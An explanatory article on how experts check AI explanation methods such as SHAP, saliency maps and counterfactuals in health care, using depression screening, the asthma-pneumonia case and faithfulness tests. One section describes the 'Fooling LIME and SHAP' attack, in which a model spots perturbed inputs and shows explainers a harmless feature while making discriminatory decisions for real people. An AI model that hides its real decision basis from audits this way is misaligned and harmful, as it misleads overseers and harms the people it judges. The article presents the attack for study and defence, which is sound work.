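# Expert Checking of AI Explanations in Health Care and Behavioural Assessment

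## What is being checked, and by whom

Explanation methods report which features of an input drove an AI model's output, or what change to the input would have altered it. Developers attach them to models that analyse scans, laboratory values, voices, faces and case files, because most of these models are too complex for a person to follow from input to output. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) defines explainability as the property that lets a person reconstruct why an AI system made a prediction.

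In health care and social work, the readers of AI explanations are often clinicians, psychologists and social workers who must decide what to do about a person. They can easily assume that a feature that influenced the model's output also caused the person's condition or conduct. Until someone has tested it, the feature is only a candidate cause. Expert checking examines whether this assumption is justified.

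### One flag, three claims

Suppose a man of 67 talks to a camera for a few minutes before a clinic appointment. Screening software flags him as probably depressed and lists slow speech and little facial movement as the reasons.

The man is invented, but research systems already produce similar reports. In *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment* (2026), Hu, Song and colleagues print a sample report from their system, BehavDep. The report gives a 74.2% probability of depression, then scores for speech latency (delay before answering), long pauses, reduced blinking and a few other behaviours. They offer the system as a research aid and say it should not replace professional assessment. Voice analysis in general is not yet ready for use in practice, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Vocal Biomarkers for Mental Health* (2026).

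A clinician could read three separate claims into the man's report, and each needs its own evidence.

The claim about the model is that slow speech and a still face pushed the output towards "depressed". An engineer can test this without meeting the patient, by altering the speech rate in the input, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the output changes. The names of the features need checking too. BehavDep compresses a recording into a list of numbers, projects that list into the same mathematical space as phrases such as "long pauses", and scores each phrase by the cosine of the angle between the two, which measures how closely they line up. It does not time the pauses directly, so a high score for "long pauses" does not establish that the person paused for long. Hu and colleagues write that the concepts "do not constitute clinically verified behavioral indicators".

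The claim about the patient is that this man speaks slowly and moves his face little because he is depressed. The recording can settle whether he speaks and moves this way. *EDA* (Fu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for assessing depression that stores the start and end time of every cue, so that a reviewer can watch the clip. In a second pass, an AI model checks whether the clip supports the cue. Fu and colleagues caution that these records show how an observation entered the assessment but do not establish that it is correct or relevant.

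The second half needs a history and an examination, because other conditions produce the same signs. The review *Depression and Parkinson's disease* lists a flat expression and slow speech among the symptoms common to both illnesses. BehavDep's sample report includes reduced blinking, which is usual from the early stage of Parkinson's disease, according to *The Story behind the Mask* (Bianchini, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2024), a review of hypomimia, the loss of facial movement in that disease. The American Psychiatric Association notes that researchers have also linked speech rate and pauses to stress, dementia and cognitive impairment. Clinicians who overdiagnose depression in people with Parkinson's disease may undertreat the Parkinson's disease, according to *Behind the Mask*, another review. The *German Society of Neurology guidelines for the diagnosis and treatment of cognitive impairment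 and affective disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* point out that the standard criteria for depression may not readily apply to these patients.

The claim about action is that treatment should follow. The US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), in *Depression and Suicide Risk in Adults* (2023), advises that every positive screening result should lead to further assessment to confirm the diagnosis, establish how severe the symptoms are and look for other psychological problems. Judging whether psychotherapy or medication would then help requires evidence from treatment trials and knowledge of the man's circumstances, and the report contains neither. It also does not show what to treat. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, observe that treating a symptom need not affect the underlying condition, even when the treatment changes the model's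 output. Speech coaching might well lower this man's score without changing his mood or his Parkinson's disease.

Any of these claims can be true while another is false. The software may have relied on a man's still face, as reported, when he has Parkinson's disease and no depression. Or he may be depressed and speak slowly, but the model responded to background noise in the clinic. That report would look right to everyone in the room, and the error would become apparent only with a later patient.

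### Kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each input feature a share of the credit for one prediction. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, used the popular method SHAP to show doctors how this works. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and adds or subtracts an amount for each feature to reach the prediction for the person. With made-up numbers for the man above, the average might be 0.20, slow speech might add 0.30, the still face might add 0.25, and an ordinary vocabulary might subtract 0.05, which gives 0.70. The credit is always relative to a reference. Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, explained a model that predicts death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours by comparing each patient with the median of 100 training cases. A different reference group could have produced different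 shares for the same patient.

For images, the attribution is a saliency map, a heatmap of the regions that influenced the output. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* sorts the techniques by how they produce the map. Perturbation methods alter parts of the image and measure how much the output changes. Gradient methods calculate how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. On a mammogram, the map might show a red patch over one area of tissue. Haufe and colleagues write that a radiologist would probably trust a cancer diagnosis if the patch fell on tissue the radiologist also considered cancerous.

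A counterfactual is a version of the input changed so that the model gives a different output. In one example from Brown and colleagues, a hospital patient would have dropped out of the top 5% of risk with a lower heart rate, slower breathing, less supplied oxygen and higher blood pressure. The method finds such a version by replacing as few features as possible with values from other patients. The result is not a treatment plan, since turning down the oxygen would lower the risk score but could harm the patient. Hu and colleagues apply the same idea to behaviour by editing concepts such as "slow speech" and "reduced facial movement" inside the model.

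Some systems explain an output by showing the clinician similar past cases. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a review, includes this method among explanations of single outputs. The depression tool might display three earlier patients with comparable recordings and their eventual diagnoses. The usefulness of this explanation depends on what counts as similar, because two people can match on speech rate and facial movement but have different illnesses, which is the problem in the man's case.

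Language models can write out their reasons. The review *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes systems of cooperating AI agents that produce stepwise reasoning and usually link it to clinical guidelines or research literature. A written reason for the flag might be a paragraph on psychomotor slowing with a link to a guideline. The reader can follow the link to confirm that the guideline exists and supports the text, but it is much harder to confirm that the paragraph describes how the model reached its answer.

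The remaining option is to use a model simple enough to read directly, which Röber and colleagues call a glass-box model. Their example is a set of short, weighted rules that together produce the prediction. A depression screen of this type might add two points for speech below a set rate and one point for few smiles, and flag anyone with three points. The rules are the model, so there is no separate explanation that could misdescribe it. This settles the claim about the model but leaves the other two open. A rule-based explanation, which Brown and colleagues also tested, instead describes a complex model from outside. It gives a set of conditions, such as a heart rate above 92 and three others, under which the model's prediction is unlikely to change whatever the remaining values are.

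### Terms for what can go wrong

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to an expert, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that conflating the two is dangerous, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) raises the same concern about language models, whose explanations can be fluent and persuasive but still miss the computations that influenced the output.

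A clinician reading a report can judge whether it is plausible but usually cannot judge whether it is faithful. Some designs make reports sound plausible even when they are unfaithful. BehavDep describes people with a fixed bank of 45 phrases, which Hu and colleagues compiled from the clinical literature on depression. Its reports will therefore tend to sound like depression whatever the model has detected, and the bank has no phrase for a tremor or a poor microphone.

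A confounder is a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, and so creates a misleading association between them. Parkinson's disease can play this part. It stiffens the face, and about half of those who have it experience depression at some time, according to *Depression and Parkinson's disease*. In a group that includes many such patients, still faces and depression would go together even if neither produced the other. (An association of this kind can be useful for prediction and worthless as a guide to causes.)

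A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the condition. Amann and colleagues describe a case published in 2018, in which a model from Mount Sinai hospital identified high-risk patients from their X-rays but did far worse at other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the machine that Mount Sinai used for patients in intensive care.

The label is often the weak point. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that developers use in training in place of what they want to know, such as an observer's rating in place of a person's felt affect (emotion and mood). One of the two datasets behind BehavDep pairs interviews with scores on the PHQ-8, a questionnaire on which people rate their own symptoms. A model trained on those scores learns to predict them, which is close to, but not the same as, predicting depression.

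Finally, automation bias is the reader's tendency to follow a machine's advice even when available evidence contradicts it. A clinician shows this bias by noticing the man's tremor but still writing "depression" because the software did.

### Whole models and single cases

Experts can review a model before anyone uses it, or review its output for one person while it is in use. Amann and colleagues make a similar distinction between "first level" explainability, which shows how a system reaches conclusions in general, and "second level" explainability, which shows which features mattered for an individual prediction. They compare this with laboratory tests, where doctors know the chemical reactions a blood test relies on but cannot explain why a particular sample gave the value it did. AI systems can often give both kinds of explanation, which technical writers call global and local.

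In model-level review, reviewers examine many cases together. They can ask where the labels came from, which features rank highest overall, and whether errors are concentrated in one group of patients or one hospital. They should notice at this stage that the depression tool often flags people with Parkinson's disease, but they cannot tell from this review whether the man in the clinic is one of them.

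Case-level review has the opposite limits. The clinician can examine the man and find the stiffness in his arms, but sees such patients one at a time and may never learn that the tool is wrong about most of them. Amann and colleagues expect explanations to help mainly with systematic errors of this sort. Random errors are harder to spot and will probably pass unnoticed whenever the doctor agrees with the tool. Amann and colleagues also doubt that doctors will often have time to work out in depth why their judgement differs from the tool's.

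The two levels of review can inform each other if clinicians report bad cases to the developers, as Amann and colleagues recommend. Without such reports, a clinician's discovery helps only the patient being treated, and the tool does not change. A validation loop is an arrangement in which experts review explanations and their verdicts change the decision, the model or the explanation.

### Who can review, and what they can see

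Clinicians see the patient's gait, medication list, family history and course of illness over months, most of which never reached the software. They are best placed to test the claim about the patient and, with the treatment literature, the claim about action. They seldom see the training data, so they mostly have to rely on other people's work to test the claim about the model.

The checker is often a statistician or a machine-learning engineer with access to the model and its data. Haufe and colleagues argue that nobody can meaningfully interpret a model's behaviour without knowing how the features in its training data relate to one another. For the depression tool, a statistician could count how many people in the training set had Parkinson's disease and compare the tool's error rates for people with and without it. If nobody recorded that diagnosis, the comparison is impossible, and a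 clinic would want to know that before buying the tool.

Social scientists examine how the labels were assigned and what the behaviour means in its setting. The USPSTF notes that in US primary care, Black and Hispanic/Latino patients are less likely than White patients to be diagnosed with depression or anxiety. A model trained on those diagnoses would learn this gap along with the signs of illness, and its explanations could still list sensible symptoms. A social scientist may also ask whether little eye contact with an interviewer signals withdrawal or politeness in the community concerned, which neither the model's code nor a physical examination can show.

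The person assessed knows things that no one else involved can observe. Major depression, in the definition that the USPSTF takes from the American diagnostic manual DSM-5, involves at least two weeks of persistent sadness or lack of interest in everyday activities. A few minutes of video cannot cover two weeks, and the man has to report his own sadness. He also knows whether he has always talked slowly, slept badly the night before or disliked the camera. He usually sees less of the software than any other possible reviewer, and Amann and colleagues point out that patients depend on their clinician to convey an explanation accurately and in words they understand. He can dispute "slow speech" only if the clinician tells him the software listed it.

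## Why a model's reason is not yet a cause

In the invented example of the man of 67, slow speech added 0.30 to his depression score. The formula behind that number shows that it measures something narrower than how much slow speech matters to his illness, though a clinician could mistake it for that.

### What a Shapley value measures

SHAP, the method in that example, rests on the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Here the players are the features, and the proceeds are the gap between this person's prediction and the average prediction. The value for feature *j* is

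$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*F* is the full set of *n* features. *S* is any group of features that leaves out *j*, including the empty group, and |*S*| is the number of features in it. *v*(*S*) is the model's average output when only the features in *S* are known for this person, so the square bracket is the change in output when *j* is added to *S*. The fraction weights that change by the probability that exactly the features in *S* would come before *j* if someone revealed the man's features one at a time in random order. (The exclamation mark denotes a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.) The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when feature *j* is revealed, taken over every possible order.

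*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains that, for a model that adds up weighted features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the person's value and the average. Suppose the depression score rises by 0.1 for each second of delay before an answer, the average delay is one second and the man takes four. His delay gets a SHAP value of 0.1 × 3 = 0.30. This is the delay's share of the model's output, which is different from the effect of changing something about the patient.

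Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish causation within an algorithm from causation in the world. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, but in the world, the attribute that the model predicts may cause the features.

The formula also leaves open what values *v*(*S*) should use for the features outside *S*. The marginal version draws them from the whole reference group, while the conditional version draws them only from people who match this person on the features in *S*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the two agree only when the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues show the difference with a model that uses one feature but not a second, which is always identical to the first. The conditional version gives half the credit to the unused feature, and the marginal version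 gives it none. Many writers call the marginal version "interventional", which can mislead readers because the intervention is on the software's input, not on a patient.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s a research project in the United States tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One program that learned readable rules found that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls that the team asked the doctors about this rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, so the rule had the direction of the risk wrong. But they said the pattern in the data was probably real, because patients with asthma notice trouble with their breathing sooner, reach a doctor earlier and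 often go straight to intensive care.

The data could not have supplied that account. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) found the same asthma pattern when they trained a newer readable model on 9,847 patients from the project. The 46 features covered history, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-rays, but none recorded intensive care.

Invented numbers show how the reversal happens.

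| | Share in ward care | Deaths in ward care | Share in intensive care | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 90% | 10% | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
| With asthma | 10% | 20% | 90% | 6% | 7.4% |

Asthma doubles the death rate on the ward and raises it slightly in intensive care. It still looks protective overall because most patients with asthma are in intensive care, where the death rate is lower. Suppose that 20% of patients have asthma and that asthma is the model's only input. The average prediction is 0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8 × 9.5 = 9.08%. With one feature, the only possible group *S* is the empty one and its weight is 1, so the Shapley value for a patient with asthma is 7.4 − 9.08 = −1.68 percentage points.

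That explanation is faithful to the model, since asthma does lower its output by 1.68 points, but it is wrong about what asthma does to someone with pneumonia. The number combines the harm of asthma with the benefit of the care that asthma triggers. If a hospital used the score to keep these patients out of intensive care, they would lose that benefit, and 20% of them would die if the ward's death rate applied to them all.

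Adding the type of care as a second input still does not make the explanation show how much asthma adds to a patient's risk. For example, a patient with asthma in intensive care has a predicted risk of 6%. The marginal version fills in the missing type of care from the whole hospital, where 26% of patients are in intensive care, and gives asthma +4.04 points. The conditional version fills it in from other patients with asthma, 90% of whom are in intensive care, and gives asthma −0.69. The model, patient and data are the same in both versions, so the sign depends on a setting in the software. Neither figure equals the 1 point that asthma adds in intensive care or the 10 points it adds on the ward. Triage software could not use the type of care as an input anyway, because nobody has yet decided where the patient will go.

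The team never used its most accurate model, a neural network, on patients. Caruana and colleagues write that they could have corrected the asthma problem but had no way of knowing what else the network had learned. The 2015 model gave some indication of what it may have learned, because it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier and more aggressive care is again the reason. The doctors of the 1990s had no chance to question the chest pain pattern, because the old rule learner had not produced a rule about it.

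The 2015 paper presents the doctors' intensive-care explanation as fact, while in Caruana's later version the doctors say "probably". Research on related illnesses partly supports their explanation. *Differences between asthmatics and non-asthmatics hospitalised with influenza A infection* (Myles, Nguyen-Van-Tam and colleagues, 2012) covers 1,520 patients in 75 British hospitals. Of those with asthma, 11.2% died or needed intensive care, against 19.8% of the others. Earlier admission explained part of the gap, as the doctors would have expected, but so did inhaled steroids taken before admission, which neither account of the pneumonia project mentions.

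In *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients*, a study of severe sepsis, 21.6% of patients with stable asthma died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. All the patients were in intensive care, so admission alone cannot explain the difference, although doctors may admit people with asthma when they are less ill. The doctors had better reason to distrust the rule than to accept any one explanation of it.

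### Other routes to a false cause

A feature may help a model predict a condition because the condition causes the feature. Diabetes raises blood glucose, so a model that predicts diabetes will rightly rely heavily on glucose, but the high reading did not give the patient diabetes. It is often less obvious which causes which. The review *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis* discusses a model for a severe gallbladder disease in which low potassium or sodium was an important predictor, present in 87.7% of patients with the disease and 48.1% of those without. The review warns against calling this a newly discovered risk factor. The low levels could reflect how ill the patients already were, their treatment, when staff took the blood or which tests the hospital usually ran.

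A confounder can produce the association, and so can the way patients enter the data. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated 20,000 hospital patients with known causes of kidney disease and trained a model on them. It predicted well, but its SHAP values were a poor guide to the causes:

- Insulin had the strongest association with the disease, although it had no effect on it. Diabetes led to both, and the model had no record of diabetes. A doctor who stopped the insulin would probably harm the patient.
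- Greater age lowered the predicted risk, although age raised the true risk. Both age and kidney disease put people in hospital, so among inpatients the younger ones were more likely to have kidney disease.
- Smoking contributed least, although it was a true cause. It acted by raising blood pressure, and once the model had the blood pressure it gained little from knowing about the smoking.

The smoking result means that a value near zero does not rule out a factor as a cause. *Null importance* (2026) makes the general point that the meaning of a zero depends entirely on how the analyst defined *v*(*S*).

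A feature can also receive credit because it helps the model interpret another feature. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, imagine patients who eat breakfast before a glucose test. In their simulation, the reading is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus some noise. A reading of 130 is unremarkable after a breakfast with a carbohydrate value of 100, because a healthy patient would be expected to score 125. After a breakfast with a value of 20, the same reading suggests diabetes, because the expected readings are 93 without diabetes and 133 with it. It therefore makes sense for the model to use breakfast, but the conditional Shapley values make carbohydrates look protective, even though they have no effect on diabetes in the simulation.

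When a model is trained on a proxy label, the explanation may be about the wrong outcome. The pneumonia project was meant to predict who would die without hospital care, but its label was death after whatever care the patient had received. Caruana points out that the same predictions would suit an insurer, who needs to know what will happen under existing care.

When several features carry the same information, a model can use any of them. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in SHAP's own documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, describes a simulation of customers renewing a subscription. Advertising had no effect on renewal in the simulation but ranked among the top three features, because it carried information about two things that did affect it. The result would have seemed plausible, so a company could have spent more on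 advertising and discovered the mistake only when renewals failed to rise.

Two equally accurate models can give different reasons for the same prediction. One may rely on blood pressure and the other on smoking, and their accuracy gives no basis for choosing between these reasons. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, 2024) used data on heart attacks and found that the results of two attribution methods, SHAP and LIME, depended heavily on the choice of model and on correlations among the features. Changing the explanation method can also change the reason given, even when the model stays the same, although the actual cause of a patient's heart attack does not depend on the method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1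 would be perfect agreement).

Carriero and colleagues conclude that explanations are a poor basis for judging whether a model is sound, since a good model can have surprising signs. Unsurprising signs are probably the greater danger, because they give no one a reason to look further. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports a field experiment in which employment counsellors assessed people's risk of long-term unemployment. Counsellors who saw SHAP reasons were relatively more confident in their final assessment when those reasons matched what they already seemed to regard as strong causes, although the match showed only that the model and the counsellor relied on the same features.

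### Counterfactuals about race

Some explanations name a social category as the reason. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, give the example of an algorithm that rejects Nora's mortgage application. One explanation is that she would have got the loan if her income had been 60,000 dollars instead of 40,000. Another is that she would have got it if she had not been Latina. The two explanations have the same form, but Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that the second may have no clear meaning.

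Evaluating a counterfactual means holding some facts fixed, changing another and working out what follows. In Nora's case, this requires deciding what race is. On the sceptical view, races do not exist, so there is nothing to change. On the constructivist view, race is a position in a social hierarchy, marked by ancestry and appearance and created by historical events and political power. Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that anyone can vary such a position as a separate property of one person. Treating race as a biological trait would make the change easy to define, but they reject that view as scientifically outdated.

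Kasirzadeh and Smart also object to the idea of keeping everything else the same. Someone has to choose which imaginary Nora is similar enough to the real one, including whether she has the same neighbourhood, schooling and savings. They see no neutral way to make these choices, which can determine whether a counterfactual is true or false.

Kusner and colleagues, who proposed a definition of fairness based on such counterfactuals in 2017, had already replied that an experimenter can intervene on one aspect of race, such as how others perceive it. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no agreed perception of race either, so the experimenter still has to define the category.

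For some questions, the reply is stronger than they acknowledge. A researcher can give two groups of clinicians the same case file with a different race stated on it and compare their diagnoses. This measures how clinicians react to the label without requiring a theory of race. An engineer can change the race field in a model's input and record the new score. An unchanged score would not show that race is irrelevant to the model, since a postcode may carry much of the same information. Neither test shows how healthy a patient would have been as a member of another race, and on that question the objection seems right.

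A clinician who sees race listed as a reason for a high risk score has a possible cause that is too vague to test. More specific factors, such as distance from a clinic, exposure to discrimination or a doctor's reluctance to diagnose, can be tested. Kasirzadeh and Smart ask developers who use counterfactuals to state what they take race to be, whom they consulted, what they held fixed and whether a different method gives the same answer. They do not call for a ban on counterfactuals.

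### What would license a causal reading

Martin and Haufe note that observations alone cannot, in general, reveal the causal structure that produced them. Information about that structure therefore has to come from outside the model.

An analyst can state causal assumptions in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Every missing arrow is an assumption that one thing does not directly affect another. For the invented pneumonia patients, the graph might have arrows from asthma to death, from asthma to intensive care and from intensive care to death. If this graph were complete, comparing patients within the same type of care would give the direct effect of asthma on death. A doctor would object that the severity of the pneumonia also affects both the type of care and the chance of dying. Patients without asthma may reach intensive care only when they are very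 ill, which would make asthma look harmless there. The analyst would then have to measure severity and adjust for it.

Dillon and colleagues show one way to make such an adjustment, called double machine learning. The analyst uses the confounders to train two models, one to predict the suspected cause and one to predict the outcome, and then tests whether the two models' errors are correlated. In the subscription example, this method correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewal, because the data included everything that influenced advertising. The method was not reliable for discounts, because they depended on how much customers needed the product, which the data did not include.

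Several versions of the Shapley value use causal information, including the one in *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) and Martin and Haufe's, which correctly gives breakfast no credit for diabetes. These versions need a causal graph as an input, but Carriero and colleagues observe that one is rarely available for clinical models with many variables. They add that the assumptions behind a causal estimate typically hold for at most one variable in a model, such as a treatment. A single analysis is therefore unlikely to show that all ten features in a ranked list are causes.

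A randomised experiment needs fewer assumptions because random assignment balances severity and every other confounder between the groups on average. Researchers cannot assign asthma at random, but they could in principle randomise the type of care. Caruana and colleagues point out that altering or randomising patients' care to obtain better data is usually unethical, and few ethics committees would let researchers deny intensive care to severely ill patients at random.

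Circumstances sometimes create a natural experiment. Suppose intensive care is full on some days, so patients who would normally go there stay on the ward. Comparing patients who arrived on full days with those who arrived on other days would show how intensive care affects survival if two assumptions held. The first is that the two groups were equally ill on arrival, which would be false if an influenza outbreak had filled the beds. The second is that a full unit affects survival only by keeping patients out, which would be false if the ward were short of nurses on the same days. The result would apply to patients whose place depended on a free bed, but not to those so ill that the hospital would have found them a bed anyway.

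## Computer tests of whether an explanation describes the model

In the invented pneumonia data, the Shapley value for asthma described the model correctly but was wrong about the patients. Many explanations fail even at the simpler task of describing the model. Engineers can test for this by altering the model, the input or the training data and measuring how the explanation changes. These tests need no clinicians or patients, so passing them is evidence that an explanation is right about the model, but not that it is right about the patient.

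### Randomising the model

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what it has learned. Replacing them with random numbers destroys that learning, so a saliency map that reflects what the model learned should change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on classifiers of photographs, handwritten digits and clothing. They randomised the layer nearest the output, then the next, and so on to the layer nearest the image, comparing the new map with the original at each step.

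Plain gradients passed the first test, as did Grad-CAM, a popular method that builds a coarse heatmap from one of the model's last layers. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the output back to the pixels, produced almost the same map for the model with randomised weights as for the trained one. In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so the model could only memorise them. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

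They found a likely reason when they ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a model or training. Its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps. On a scan, such a map would trace the organs and any tumour with a clear border, and a doctor could easily mistake that for evidence that the model had found the tumour.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found in 2021 that the result of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. Developers therefore need to repeat the test on the medical model they intend to use. For pathology, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends randomisation checks alongside deletion tests and comparisons across hospitals, scanners and tissue stains.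 Passing the randomisation test shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, and the map can still misrepresent what the model does with them.

### Deleting the highlighted features

If a heatmap has found the regions that matter to a model, removing them should change the output more than removing regions at random. Suppose a model gives a scan a cancer score of 0.90. An engineer blanks out the region the heatmap ranks first, then the second as well, then the third, and the score falls to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.20. The drops from the original score are 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70, which average 0.53. This average is one version of a measure called the area over the perturbation curve. If blanking regions in random order gave an average drop of 0.10, the heatmap would have done much better than chance.

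However, a scan with grey squares in it is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. The 2019 ROAR benchmark dealt with this by training a new model on the altered images. Many popular methods then did no better than random rankings, according to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026). Retraining creates another problem, because the new model can learn to use features that the old one ignored.

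Engineers can also run the test in reverse, keeping only the highlighted regions and measuring how well the prediction recovers. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, a 2024 study, did this with chest X-rays. A random mask scored 0.683, higher than Grad-CAM (0.594) and its variant Grad-CAM++ (0.493), although the two Grad-CAM methods had produced more focused heatmaps. The study concludes that the measure needs caution. Poor heatmaps may partly explain the result, but a random mask also leaves pixels all over the chest, which perhaps gives the model a rough view of the whole area.

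### Models built to mislead the explanation

LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by altering a person's record many times and recording how the output changes. Many of the altered records combine values that no real person has. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, exploited this with a model of the form

$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real record} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

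Here *f* decides purely by race or sex, and *ψ* uses only a harmless feature. A separate classifier, trained to tell real records from altered ones, selects which of the two to use. Real people therefore get the discriminatory decisions of *f*, while the explanation method is mostly given the outputs of *ψ*.

One dataset held records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. LIME ranked the harmless feature first, in place of race, for every test case, and SHAP did so for 84%. With two harmless features, SHAP's figure fell to 67%. The model disguised to fool SHAP matched the original racist decisions in only 91% of cases. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

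An auditor could have detected this model's bias without any explanation by comparing its decisions for Black and White defendants on real records. A developer would have to hide bias this way on purpose, but the same methods can also produce misleading explanations of a model that was not designed to deceive, because its training does not control how it responds to patient records that could not occur in reality.

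### Planting a known shortcut

For most models, nobody knows the right explanation, so there is no reference to check an explanation against. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by creating models with a known fault. In one task, models estimated the age group of a child's bones from a hand X-ray. The researchers added a hospital's tag to the training images of every child before puberty, so that a model could use the tag as a shortcut instead of learning from the bones. In other versions, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm the fault, they added the shortcut to clean images from other groups and counted a model as faulty only if this moved more than 85% of its predictions to the shortcut's group.

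They then scored how similar each map was to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A score of 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and a score above 0.75 is high. The table gives the scores for the hand X-rays.

| Attribution method | Faulty model, tagged X-rays | Sound model, tagged X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

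The first column shows that all four methods correctly highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. The second column shows false alarms, where maps for the sound model partly highlighted the tag even though the model ignored it. Guided Backpropagation scored highest in both columns, although it had failed the randomisation test four years earlier. A method that traces sharp edges will highlight printed letters whether or not the model uses them, which may explain both results. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

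Defenders of explanation methods reply that an imperfect explanation can still expose a gross error. Their best-known example is from 2016, when LIME showed that an image classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds to Adebayo and colleagues by arguing that some explanations may reveal even shortcuts nobody suspects.

The planted shortcuts support this reply when the fault is visible and the reviewer examines an image that contains it. No map can highlight a tag on an X-ray that doesn't have one, and the methods could not conclusively reveal the fault on such images. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5, a faulty model got a median rating of 4 from people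 who saw no explanation and 3 from people who saw one. Explanations therefore lowered the faulty model's rating, but only to the midpoint of the scale, and one kind of explanation also lowered the sound model's rating to 3. The faulty model's median fell to 2 only among people who knew about possible shortcuts and used TCAV, a method that measures a model's reliance on a concept the user names.

An explanation is therefore most useful for raising a suspicion. Once someone suspects that the model relies on the tag, pasting the tag onto X-rays without one and counting how many predictions change is a more direct test than studying more heatmaps.

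### Comparing methods on the same case

Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement between two explanation methods is informative only if both are meant to compute the same quantity. They advise checking first that both methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same features and treat missing features in the same way. Raw gradients and SHAP values are different quantities, so they need not match, and a mismatch does not prove that either is wrong.

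In pathology, the best method also depends on the test. Yesil Science's *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) reports that Costa da Silva compared four methods on three neural networks that look for cancer in patches of lymph node tissue. Grad-CAM++ agreed best with areas that pathologists had marked, scoring 0.52. This score is the area shared by the heatmap and the marking, divided by the total area they cover. Two regions of equal size score 0.52 when they share about two thirds of their area. SHAP did best on a deletion test, with an area over the perturbation curve of 0.61.

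Yesil Science suggests that hospitals use Grad-CAM++ for daily work and SHAP for audits. Pathologists would then see the more plausible explanation for every patient, while the more faithful one would be used only for occasional checks. This seems backwards if pathologists are meant to catch the model's errors. The results come from a single set of images, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

Agreement with experts is a common test of explanations, but it measures plausibility. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists at locating ten common conditions. All seven did worse than the radiologists, according to Ridley's trade press report, *Solving the 'black box'*. Grad-CAM did worst relative to the radiologists on small findings with complex shapes, and did better when the model was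 more confident.

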